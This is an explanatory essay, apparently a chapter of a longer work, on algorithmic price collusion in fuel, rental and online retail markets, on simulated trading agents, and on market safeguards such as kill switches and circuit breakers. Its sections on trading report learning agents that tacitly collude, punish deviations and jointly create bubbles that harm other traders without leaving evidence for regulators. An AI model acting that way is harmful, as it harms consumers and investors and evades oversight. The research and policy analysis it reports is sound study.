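Simulations show that pricing algorithms can keep prices high, but not that they do so in real markets. To find out, researchers need to know which firms use algorithms, and few firms disclose this. Economists have worked around this for German fuel stations and for online retailers and apartments in the United States. In finance, they still can't tell which traders use learning algorithms, so the evidence comes from simulations.

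### German fuel stations

Pricing software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. The stations must report their prices to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these reports in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study whether the software raised margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost to the station.

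The economists had to infer which stations had adopted the software. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The method uses four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each measure, they looked for the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

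A station that expects more traffic may buy software and raise its margin for that reason, even if the software has no effect, so comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading. Assad and colleagues instead predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, and measured how margins changed with this prediction. They used this share as a predictor, or instrumental variable, because a brand's headquarters may help all its stations pay for new technology, whatever the conditions at any one site. The estimate would be wrong if brands that promoted the software also changed something else that affected margins, such as their general pricing policy.

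This method gives an average margin increase of about 15% from adoption, but no increase at stations without a nearby competitor. That difference makes two innocent explanations less likely, because better demand forecasts or a brand's decision to charge more everywhere should also raise margins at stations with no rivals.

Markets with exactly two stations allow a sharper test, because researchers can compare those where neither, one or both stations adopted a pricing program. A program that sets better prices should benefit its owner even if the rival has none, whereas programs can hold each other's prices up only if both stations have one. A 2020 version of the study by Assad and the same co-authors found no change in margins when one of the two stations adopted and a 28% rise when both did. The later analysis added markets with three stations and found a rise of almost 40% when every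 station had adopted. The pattern was more stable between versions than the size of the rise. If the margin was 8 cents a litre, a 40% rise would add €1.60 to the price of a 50-litre tank.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) also reported in a working paper that margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. They took this as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other, since better forecasts should have raised margins sooner. But a station that changes its price ten times a day makes only 3,650 decisions in a year, while the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations needed about 850,000 periods to settle. Commercial programs start by training on past data, which may explain part of the difference. The delay may also have occurred because managers needed a year to trust the software.

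Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method partly explains the faster reaction, because it used reaction speed as one of four signs of adoption. The difference between responses to cuts and rises is more informative, and it is consistent with stations punishing price cuts to enforce collusion. But nobody has forced a real station to cut its price to test whether the response would make the cut unprofitable, as researchers can in a simulation. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the fuel brands or the software companies.

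They also don't know whether rival stations bought the same program. If the stations did, the supplier may have coordinated them, and the result would be weaker evidence that separate programs learn to cooperate. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out who supplies whom.

### Online retailers that react at different speeds

Prices can also rise without punishment or learning, simply because one seller reacts faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023) studied this in *Competition in pricing algorithms*, using allergy medicine prices at the five largest online retailers in that category. Some large online retailers change prices several times an hour, while others do so only once a week.

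The earlier example of two sellers with linear demand shows how speed matters. When both choose their prices at the same time, both charge 6.67 and earn 444. Now suppose that one seller sets its price for a week, while the other has a program that can respond at once. The fast seller's most profitable response is

fast price = 5 + 0.25 × slow price

The slow seller knows that if it cuts its price by 1, the program will cut by 0.25 and win back some of the customers. Its own sales therefore depend on its price as follows:

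100 − 10 × slow price + 5 × (5 + 0.25 × slow price) = 125 − 8.75 × slow price

The slow seller now does best to charge 7.14, and the fast seller's program responds with 6.79, so both prices are above 6.67. The slow seller earns 446 and the fast one 460. Both gain, and the fast one gains more.

The program charges whatever earns the most at the time rather than punishing anyone, and prices would stay high even if neither seller cared about future profits. When Brown and MacKay simulated the market for allergy medicines, they estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5%.

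Shoppers pay more at every retailer, even the cheapest. The law review article *Dynamic pricing algorithms consumer harm and regulatory response* (2022) describes a shopper who finds the same pack of Allegra, an allergy medicine, for $17, $14 and $13. She buys the $13 pack and thinks she has paid the competitive price, but all three prices may be above it. Comparing prices helps her avoid the most expensive seller, but she still can't tell what the sellers would charge if none of them could react so fast.

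Speed alone doesn't explain the German results well. In Brown and MacKay's model, one fast seller is enough to raise both sellers' prices, but margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted the software. However, a fuel station without software may still change its price several times a day, so the difference in speed may have been much smaller than between the online retailers.

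### Rent-setting software and the shared supplier

RealPage, a software company in Texas, recommends apartment rents to American landlords who compete for the same tenants. In a lawsuit filed in August 2024, the US Department of Justice alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data, such as the rents in signed leases and the number of empty apartments, and that its software used one landlord's data to recommend rents to others.

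In the example with linear demand, a supplier that wanted to maximise the two sellers' combined profit would recommend a price of 10 to both on the first day, with no period of learning. As before, each seller could earn more by undercutting the other, so the arrangement works only if most clients follow the recommendations. The Justice Department therefore objected to software features that encouraged landlords to accept recommendations.

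Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, where the supplier is the hub and its clients are the spokes. The supplier's program is a common agent, meaning a single delegate that serves several competing owners. High rents set this way are evidence that competitors can coordinate through an intermediary, as cartels did long before computers, but they provide little evidence about whether delegates with opposed owners learn to cooperate.

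A shared supplier can weaken competition without aiming for joint profit. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models two firms whose algorithms make correlated predictions about what customers will pay. A firm might even choose a less accurate algorithm because its predictions match its rival's. American courts don't treat parallel pricing alone as illegal. They look for further signs of an agreement, and a firm's decision to give up accuracy to match its competitors could be one.

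Rents can also rise for legitimate reasons. *Between Efficiency and Illegality* argues that pricing algorithms can cut costs by managing prices, stock and capacity better, and may help competition. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found evidence of both more responsive pricing and coordination. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns, as one would expect from better information. But a model in which landlords with the software maximised their joint profit fitted the rents better than one in which each maximised its own. They estimated that coordination raised rents by about $25 a month per apartment. This figure depends on their model of how tenants choose between buildings, since nobody observed what the rents would have been without coordination.

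In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that anticompetitive pricing cost tenants in apartments priced by algorithms an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Tenants in other buildings may also pay higher rents, because landlords without the software can charge more when their competitors do.

According to Clark and Ershov, tenants and others brought more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023. In October 2025, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims. The following month, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a separate settlement. It bars RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and lets it train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. RealPage must also redesign features that limited rent cuts and accept a monitor.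 It pays no fine and admits no wrongdoing.

A case about Las Vegas hotels shows how important pooled data is to legal claims over shared pricing software. Guests sued hotels that used the same software, but a federal appeals court ruled against the guests in August 2025. It held that competitors don't restrain trade by separately licensing the same software. On appeal, the guests did not claim that the software had passed one hotel's confidential data to another.

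New York and California have since passed their own laws. New York's, which took effect in December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several owners. RealPage sued to overturn it, arguing that it restricts free speech. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers all industries. It prohibits both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. It also makes such cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to show at the outset that the firms are unlikely to have acted independently.

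All these measures target a common supplier. If each landlord had its own program, and the programs learned from public rents not to undercut each other, neither the settlement nor the two laws would prevent this. The German drivers have no obvious legal remedy either. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a firm that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law. Like Calvano and colleagues, they suggest that authorities could test programs in simulated markets.

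### Traders that hold back on good information

A speculator who knows that a share is too cheap wants to buy it before the price rises, but her purchases raise the price. Suppose two speculators know that good news has made a share worth 12 cents more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by a cent, and they pay the new price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys 4,000 shares, the price rises by 8 cents and each earns $160. If each buys only 3,000, the price rises by 6 cents and each earns $180. This restraint leaves the price 6 cents too low instead of 4, so other people trade at a less accurate price.

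Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that Q-learning programs learn this kind of restraint in a simulated market. Besides the speculators and a market maker, the market has noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, such as a need for cash. It also has long-term investors, who buy more when the price falls and don't follow the news.

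The programs limit their orders for different reasons depending on how noisy the market is. When noise traders are few and long-term investors strongly influence the price, the programs learn to punish large orders, which they can't see directly but can infer from the price. In the example, a speculator who buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000 earns $202.50, but the price rises by 7.5 cents instead of 6. If noise normally moves the price by only 0.3 cents, the other speculator can tell from the extra 1.5 cents that she bought more, and responds by trading aggressively for a while, which lowers both speculators' profits.

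If noise normally moves the price by 6 cents, an extra 1.5 cents doesn't prove that a rival has traded more aggressively. Dou and colleagues show mathematically that threats can't sustain collusion in a sufficiently noisy market, even among perfectly rational traders. The programs still limit their trading because of the learning bias described in Tran and Yu's experiment. The bias mainly discourages large orders, because their profits vary most. Dou and colleagues call the mechanism based on threats "artificial intelligence" and the one based on learning bias "artificial stupidity".

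Goldstein (2026) reports in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that profits were well above the competitive level when noise was low or high, but not in between, where neither threats nor bias sustained collusion well. When threats sustain restraint, less noise and more patient programs increase the profits from collusion. When bias is the cause, less noise reduces those profits and patience makes little difference.

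Programs that rely on threats earn their extra profits mainly from long-term investors, while programs with a learning bias earn theirs mainly from noise traders. In both cases, the market becomes less liquid and its prices reflect less information, which affects anyone who uses those prices to value a company.

In all of these simulations, the speculators ran the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues think this similarity would arise by itself in real markets, partly because firms build on the same underlying models. They also argue that no speculator would adopt a better algorithm, because its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would vanish. The latency race gives reason to doubt this, since trading firms bought faster connections even though they could have foreseen that their rivals would do the same.

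Goldstein considers simulations of AI agents more reliable than laboratory experiments with people, because awareness of being in a laboratory can't change how a program behaves. But a real market can still differ from the simulated one. Calvano and colleagues' programs lost most of their extra profit when they were matched with partners they hadn't trained with, and a real exchange has many more participants, who come and go. Learning programs are nevertheless coming into use on exchanges. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a type of order on Nasdaq that uses reinforcement learning.

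Punishment has also been found with a more modern learning method. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of neural networks that each had to sell 100 units of an asset over ten rounds. Both would do best if each sold 10 units every round, but each gains by selling early, before the other pushes the price down. In all ten pairs, the programs sold more slowly than competitors would and both got better prices, so buyers paid more.

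Koulouris and Campajola then forced one program to make a larger first sale that would have been profitable if the other had not reacted. The other program sold faster over the next four rounds, which cost the first one more than it had gained. Their related study, *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026), found that such restraint was much more common when programs could remember recent prices and their own trades. The test of punishment covered only one kind of deviation, and the price moved almost entirely because of the two programs' trades. Dou and colleagues' result suggests punishment would be harder to sustain in a noisier market.

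### Cooperation that makes prices less stable

So far, machine cooperation has kept prices too high or made them less accurate, without making them swing. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) presents work with Goldstein and Ji in which cooperation does make prices swing. The trading programs can plan, meaning they estimate how today's trade will change tomorrow's market. They trade alongside trend followers, who buy after a price rises and sell after it falls.

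An invented example shows how planning pays. Good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $104. Every 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by $1, gradually as the order trades, and trend followers buy 500 shares for every dollar by which the price has just risen. The speculators act together:

| Step | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|
| Speculators buy 6,000 shares | 100 | 106 |
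| Trend followers buy 3,000 shares | 106 | 109 |
| Speculators sell 5,000 shares | 109 | 104 |

The speculators buy at an average of $103 and sell at an average of $106.50. Including the 1,000 shares they keep, which are worth $104 each, they make $18,500. Without trend followers, the most they could earn from the news is $8,000, by buying 4,000 shares until the price reached $104. The other $10,500 comes from the trend followers, who lose that amount by paying an average of $107.50 for shares worth $104. The price rises by $9 and then falls by $5, although the news justified a rise of only $4.

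This scheme is harder to sustain than high fuel prices. Once the price reaches $109, each speculator wants to sell before the others, because the first shares sell for $109 and the last for $104. If one speculator sells so early that no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish her, since they can withhold only profits that depended on the bubble. Dou nevertheless reports that planning programs learned, without communicating, to create bubbles together and then unwind them. They did so when trend followers strongly influenced the price, and they created artificial slumps in the same way. According to Goldstein, simpler Q-learning programs, which only react to past results, did not produce this pattern.

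The speculators' cooperation is strategically stable, in that each learns to stick to the joint plan, but the plan makes the price dynamically unstable. Better cooperation would make the swings larger. The crash of May 2010 had no such plan behind it. More varied strategies or a brief trading halt may interrupt an accidental cascade like that one, but a halt alone would not remove the profit from a bubble that several programs have learned to create.

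Goldstein describes the papers as work in progress, and the bubbles exist only in simulations. Human manipulators have long pushed up prices to sell to latecomers, but they usually had to agree on a plan, which left evidence for investigators. Regulators who look for communication or intent would find neither among the algorithms. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) brought the work to a wider audience in October.

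A month later, in November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, similarly warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify market swings and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall had raised the possibility of collusion between "deep trading agents" in a 2024 speech at the University of Exeter. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). His later warning concerns what such agents could do, and the simulations make it plausible without showing how likely it is.

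Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reported that, in the Exeter speech, Hall also called for rigorous testing and said that heads of trading would be responsible if their programs caused trouble. That gives a firm a reason to test its own program, but the bubbles in Dou's simulations arise only when several programs trade together, so a firm that tested its program alone might find nothing wrong. The firm has no right to use its competitors' programs for a joint test, though a regulator might be able to demand them.

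## How exchanges halt and reverse failures, and what states lack

A firm that trades on an exchange accepts that the exchange may stop its program at any moment. Other safeguards limit the damage before and after a stop. Brokers must check orders before sending them, exchanges can cancel completed trades, clearing houses pay when a trader can't, and central banks lend when too many institutions need cash at once.

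### Limits inside the firm

An SEC rule adopted in November 2010 requires American brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that are probably mistakes or that would take the firm or a client past a preset financial limit. Many firms and exchanges also have a kill switch, which cancels all of a firm's standing orders and blocks new ones.

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lacked adequate controls of this kind in 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight wrote new software for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones, but a technician copied it to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated the old program. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that this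 program used to detect when it had filled an order.

When the market opened on 1 August, the old program started and kept sending orders when it should have stopped. In 45 minutes it turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and short positions worth $3.15 billion in other stocks. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where many of these trades collected, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the failure worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old program there too. A kill switch would have helped because staff could have used it without understanding the fault.

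The 2010 rule was already in force, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule (law firm Seward & Kissel, *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million*). A group of investors saved the company from bankruptcy, and it later merged with the trading firm Getco (Finextra, *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*).

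Designers of AI trading agents have so far paid little attention to such controls. None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to answer. None of the seven designs with published code enforces loss or position limits outside the model.

### Five seconds without trading

A safeguard against chains of stop-loss orders, in which each sale lowers the price enough to set off the next, triggered the pause in E-mini futures on 6 May 2010. As Kirilenko and colleagues explain, the exchange's computer halted trading if such a chain would have moved the price by more than 6 index points, about 0.5% at the time. For five seconds traders could add, change or cancel orders, but nothing traded. The exchange then matched the waiting orders in an auction, as it does at the start of each day, and normal trading resumed.

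The auction let all the bids that had arrived during the pause compete for the waiting sell orders, whereas in continuous trading each sell order would have taken whatever bids were left when it arrived. The price steadied immediately afterwards, which suggests that the pause worked, but this is one case, and buyers might have returned anyway at so low a price. The pause also applied only to the futures exchange, and the worst disruption in many shares came after it.

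### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010 the SEC approved trading halts for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes (Rooney, in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*). Price bands, which prevent trades outside a permitted range, later replaced this rule. The SEC approved the bands in May 2012, along with changes to the halts that stop the whole market, according to its *Investor Bulletin*.

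*The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains how the bands work. If a large company's share has averaged $50 over the last five minutes, it may trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the cheapest offer to sell stays at $47.50 for more than 15 seconds, trading in it pauses everywhere for at least five minutes.

The main thresholds in the United States and South Korea are as follows:

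| Market | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US, large company's share | 5% from the recent average | No trades beyond the band, then a pause |
| US, most smaller companies' shares | 10% from the recent average | The same |
| US, whole market | Fall of 7% or 13% from the previous close | 15-minute halt |
| US, whole market | Fall of 20% | Closed for the day |
| South Korea, whole market | Fall of 8% or 15% | 20-minute halt, then a 10-minute auction |
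| South Korea, whole market | Fall of 20% | Closed for the day |

The American bands are wider for very cheap shares, and for some shares near the end of the day.

Because the band follows the recent average, it stops sudden falls but not gradual ones. A share that loses 0.5% every minute stays close to its five-minute average and never reaches the band, yet after an hour it has lost 26%. The market-wide thresholds don't move during the day, so they can stop a slow fall, but only if it affects most shares.

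The committee that runs the price bands concluded in the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* that their widths needed no change. In 2026 the SEC approved bands for the overnight trading that several exchanges plan to introduce. The proposal covered 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*.

### The morning of 1,278 halts

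The bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when a fall in Asian markets spread to the United States. American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these pauses, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products were funds that hold a basket of shares, as SPY does. ICI, the association of American fund companies, reported that some halts came within a minute of trading reopening.

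Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. When the market opened that morning, nearly half of the shares held by the affected funds hadn't started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, partly because of the exchange's safeguards, so arbitrageurs couldn't be sure what the funds were worth. The exchange's safeguards for shares therefore helped to destabilise the funds. The late openings can't fully explain the swings, though, because a fund that held Nasdaq shares also swung violently, and Nasdaq opens its shares electronically at 9:30.

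Gerig and Murphy looked for what distinguished the funds that paused. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest, and the quarter whose order books had thinned most were five times as likely as the quarter whose books had thinned least. The largest difference was in how closely funds usually followed the American market, with the top quarter 21 times as likely to pause as the bottom quarter.

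The market-wide halt never started because the official S&P 500 index showed a fall of only 5.2%, although SPY fell 7.8%. An SEC staff summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, explains that the index used Friday's closing price for any share that hadn't yet opened on its main exchange. If shares making up 40% of an index calculated this way haven't opened and the rest have fallen by 8%, the index shows a fall of 4.8%. The lack of a halt may have done little harm, since SPY had risen above its opening price by 9:40.

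Exchanges also used to resume trading at different times. If a share's main exchange hadn't reopened trading ten minutes after a pause began, other exchanges could resume without it. Under the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), the other exchanges must wait for the main exchange unless it has a technical fault, and nobody may trade the share without price bands.

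A halt in one market can also cause trouble in another. When the pound fell in October 2016, the Chicago exchange paused trading in pound futures. The official working group thought the pause had encouraged banks to pull back from the currency market, because they had lost a price they used as a guide.

### Whether prices rush towards a halt

Traders who expect a halt may try to sell before it starts, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. If it occurs, orders should become more aggressive, trading should increase and volatility should accelerate near the threshold, according to *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018).

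*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows why even rational investors would behave this way. An optimist who has borrowed money to buy shares can normally sell some if bad news arrives. During a halt she can't, and she might lose more than she owns, so she sells shares to pay off her debt before the halt begins, and more pessimistic investors must buy them.

A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that optimists think a share is worth 100 and own 90% of all wealth, while pessimists think it is worth 80 and own the rest. Without halts, the price is roughly the average weighted by wealth:

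0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98

At the moment of a halt, nobody will hold shares with borrowed money, so the price has to fall by 18, to 80, before the pessimists will hold their part. If the pessimists owned half of the wealth, the normal price would be 90 and the drop only 10. A small group of pessimists can therefore cause a bigger drop than a large group, which Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) call surprising in an earlier draft.

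Chen and colleagues compared the model with trading in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as the market neared a halt, volatility and trading volume rose and further falls became more likely than rises. This agrees with the model, but volatility tends to rise after any large fall, so the halt's effect is hard to isolate.

In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing it for the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the market fell from the first threshold to the second within seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed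 price adjustment and increased volatility.

The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to fear being unable to sell until the next day. Something similar happened in America on 27 October 1997, when a 30-minute halt ended at 3:06 p.m. and by 3:30 prices had fallen far enough to close the market for the day. Prices stabilised the next day. Computers placed far fewer orders then, so a rush to sell before a halt doesn't require trading algorithms.

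Vereckey reports that Chen recommends wider thresholds for trading halts in more volatile markets, and triggers based on signs of disorder as well as on price. The American market halted four times within ten days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and Chen saw no obvious sign before those halts that the market had stopped working properly.

Korea's recent experience also shows that a halt can't remove a reason to sell. On 28 July 2026, its main share index fell more than 8% amid worries about war, interest rates and technology shares (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The exchange halted trading and had to do so again the next day. That was at least the eighth such halt of the year, going by The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*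 (2026) reports another on 15 October.

European exchanges pause trading in single shares much more often than across the whole market. Economists at the EU's markets regulator found that after such pauses prices fluctuated less but the gap between bids and offers was wider. Pauses thus seem to reduce both volatility and liquidity.

### Cancelling trades

After the crash of May 2010, American exchanges cancelled share trades made at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m. Suppose a share cost $40 at 2:40. An investor whose stop-loss order sold it at $15.90 got the share back, while one who sold at $16.10 lost $23.90.

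Cancellation can also hurt the traders whose buying stopped the fall. Suppose a trader bought the share at $15 and resold it at $38 ten minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, he has sold a share he doesn't own and must buy one for about $40, so he loses about $2 instead of gaining $23. A trader who expects this will hesitate to buy in the next crash, so a backstop that repairs damage afterwards can weaken the market's own recovery.

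Exchanges have since published narrower thresholds for cancelling trades in advance, which makes the risk easier to judge. They also apply these limits strictly. After Knight's failure, they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks, and Knight had to bear the losses on the rest.

### Who pays when a trader cannot

A price can recover only if traders are willing to deal with strangers during a crash. They are willing largely because a clearing house guarantees each trade. If the buyer of a futures contract goes bankrupt, the clearing house pays the seller.

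The clearing house protects itself with margin, a deposit that traders must top up as they lose money. In May 2010, a $5,000 deposit on one E-mini contract would cover a buyer's losses on a fall of 100 index points, or about 9%. If a trader defaults and the deposit is too small, the clearing house uses its own money and then a fund that all its members pay into. In September 2018 a Norwegian electricity trader, Einar Aas, defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm and left a shortfall of €114 million. Nasdaq covered €7 million, and the other members paid the remaining €107 million.

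Margin can worsen a fall in prices, because traders who can't top up their deposits must sell. The central bank is then the buyer of last resort. In September 2022 British pension funds had to sell government bonds to raise cash for margin, which lowered bond prices and led to further demands for cash. The Bank of England stopped this cycle by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in less than three weeks, and later resold them at a profit. A trading halt couldn't have replaced those purchases, because the funds would still have needed the cash.

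In October 1987, the fund that guaranteed trades on Hong Kong's futures market was far too small to cover the losses, and the stock exchange closed for the rest of the week. The government, banks and brokers put together a rescue loan of HK$2 billion. When the exchange reopened, share prices fell by a third in one day.

### Crypto markets on 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock, many of them outside any strong regulator's reach. No authority can halt them all at once, and no central bank stands ready to lend to them. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts with no end date that let traders bet many times what they deposit. If a trader's deposit runs low, the exchange's software automatically closes the position, which is called liquidation.

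On the evening of 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from a high of about $122,000 that day to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. Each liquidation of a bet on rising prices added a sale, which pushed prices closer to the level at which the next trader would be liquidated. The data company CoinGlass counted about $19 billion in positions liquidated within 24 hours, belonging to 1.6 million traders. The traders' own losses were smaller, because the $19 billion includes the borrowed part of their bets.

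The exchanges had private backstops, but some of these harmed other customers. When losing traders' deposits and the insurance fund couldn't cover the losses, Hyperliquid and other exchanges closed other customers' profitable positions to balance their books. Suppose a trader had bet that one coin would rise and, to limit his risk, that another would fall. If the exchange closed his winning bet on the fall, he was left with only the losing bet.

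On Binance, the largest exchange, a token designed to stay at a dollar briefly fell to about 65 cents while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance valued collateral at the price on its own exchange, so it liquidated the positions of some customers whose collateral had hardly lost value on other exchanges. It later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it valued such tokens.

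Nobody cancelled the trades, so a customer whose position an exchange had closed at the lowest price gained nothing from the recovery. Still, the market kept working, and bitcoin regained part of its loss within days. The case suggests that weak safeguards increase the losses from a cascade, but the comparison with the stock market is imperfect because traders there usually borrow much less.

### A market-wide switch for AI agents

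In *Agents of change*, a June speech as a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden (2026) asked whether AI traders will need their own backstop. Like other central bankers, she is concerned about agents that react alike, and she considers it unrealistic for a person to approve everything they do. Regulators therefore have to consider whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether each firm uses its models well.

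Breeden described simulations, run with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, that could test whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. They could also test whether agents' goals could include the public interest. She did not propose a particular rule.

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the price-band pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline, whereas the firms' own order freezes worked. This is one reason to look beyond existing rules. But a switch that halted only AI agents would need a reliable way to identify their orders, and it would stop agents that were buying as well as those that were selling. Korea already has a narrower measure, called a sidecar, which temporarily restricts program trading when futures prices swing sharply.

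### What states have instead

A state can adopt some of these backstops, such as a kill switch and limits on what its own weapons may do, without a market or anyone's permission. However, a trading firm that stops its program may lose a day's income, but a state that switches off its defences while its rival's weapons stay on may be unable to protect itself. An exchange avoids this problem by stopping both sides at the same instant.

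The remaining functions have no full equivalent between states:

| Function | In a market | Between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Halting both sides | The exchange | The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but its five permanent members have vetoes |
| Cancelling what happened | The exchange | Nobody, though a state may pay compensation |
| Seeing all positions | Exchanges, clearing houses and regulators | Each state's intelligence services, and inspectors where a treaty admits them |
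| Absorbing losses | Clearing-house members and the central bank | Each state, sometimes with help from allies |

Hotlines are the best-known substitute for a halt. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one message from the Soviet leader took about 12 hours to reach the American president in readable form. The two governments set up a direct link the following year. They used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, Washington used the link to tell Moscow why it was sending aircraft towards the area.

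A hotline works only if somebody uses it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and acknowledged the mistake publicly two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not informed it immediately. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. Even if a call goes through, each government must still decide to stop its own forces and then get the order to them.

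The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is closer to a pre-trade limit, because it restricts what each navy may do before a crisis begins. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other, which sometimes led to collisions. The two governments agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's vessels, and to give several days' notice of dangerous exercises. Officers from both navies met every year to go through complaints.

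One estimate puts serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year after the agreement. Relations between the two governments also improved in those years, so the agreement may not account for all of the decline. Even with the agreement in place, Soviet ships deliberately rammed two American warships in February 1988, after the warships entered Black Sea waters claimed by Moscow. Still, a ban on aiming weapons removes a signal that the other side could mistake for an attack, and it could apply to machines as well as captains. The annual meetings are too slow to interrupt a reaction between machines, but they could help correct a rule that had caused a near miss.

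Notification rules also prevent false alarms. A 1988 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles. But a notice only helps if it reaches the people or machines watching the radar. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message didn't reach the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

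No institution sees both sides' forces the way a clearing house sees traders' positions. The New START treaty came closest to this for American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, with more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications. Inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors counted missiles and warheads, but those counts don't show how software will respond to a radar signal.

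Clearing houses and alliances also spread losses differently. When a member of a clearing house defaults, payments from the other members help contain the failure. A defence guarantee can deter an attack, but if deterrence fails, an ally that honours the guarantee may have to join the fighting, which widens the war.

When an exchange cancels a mistaken trade, it returns both parties to nearly where they were. Compensation can't do the same where people have died. In July 1988 the crew of an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

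### What mild outcomes are evidence of

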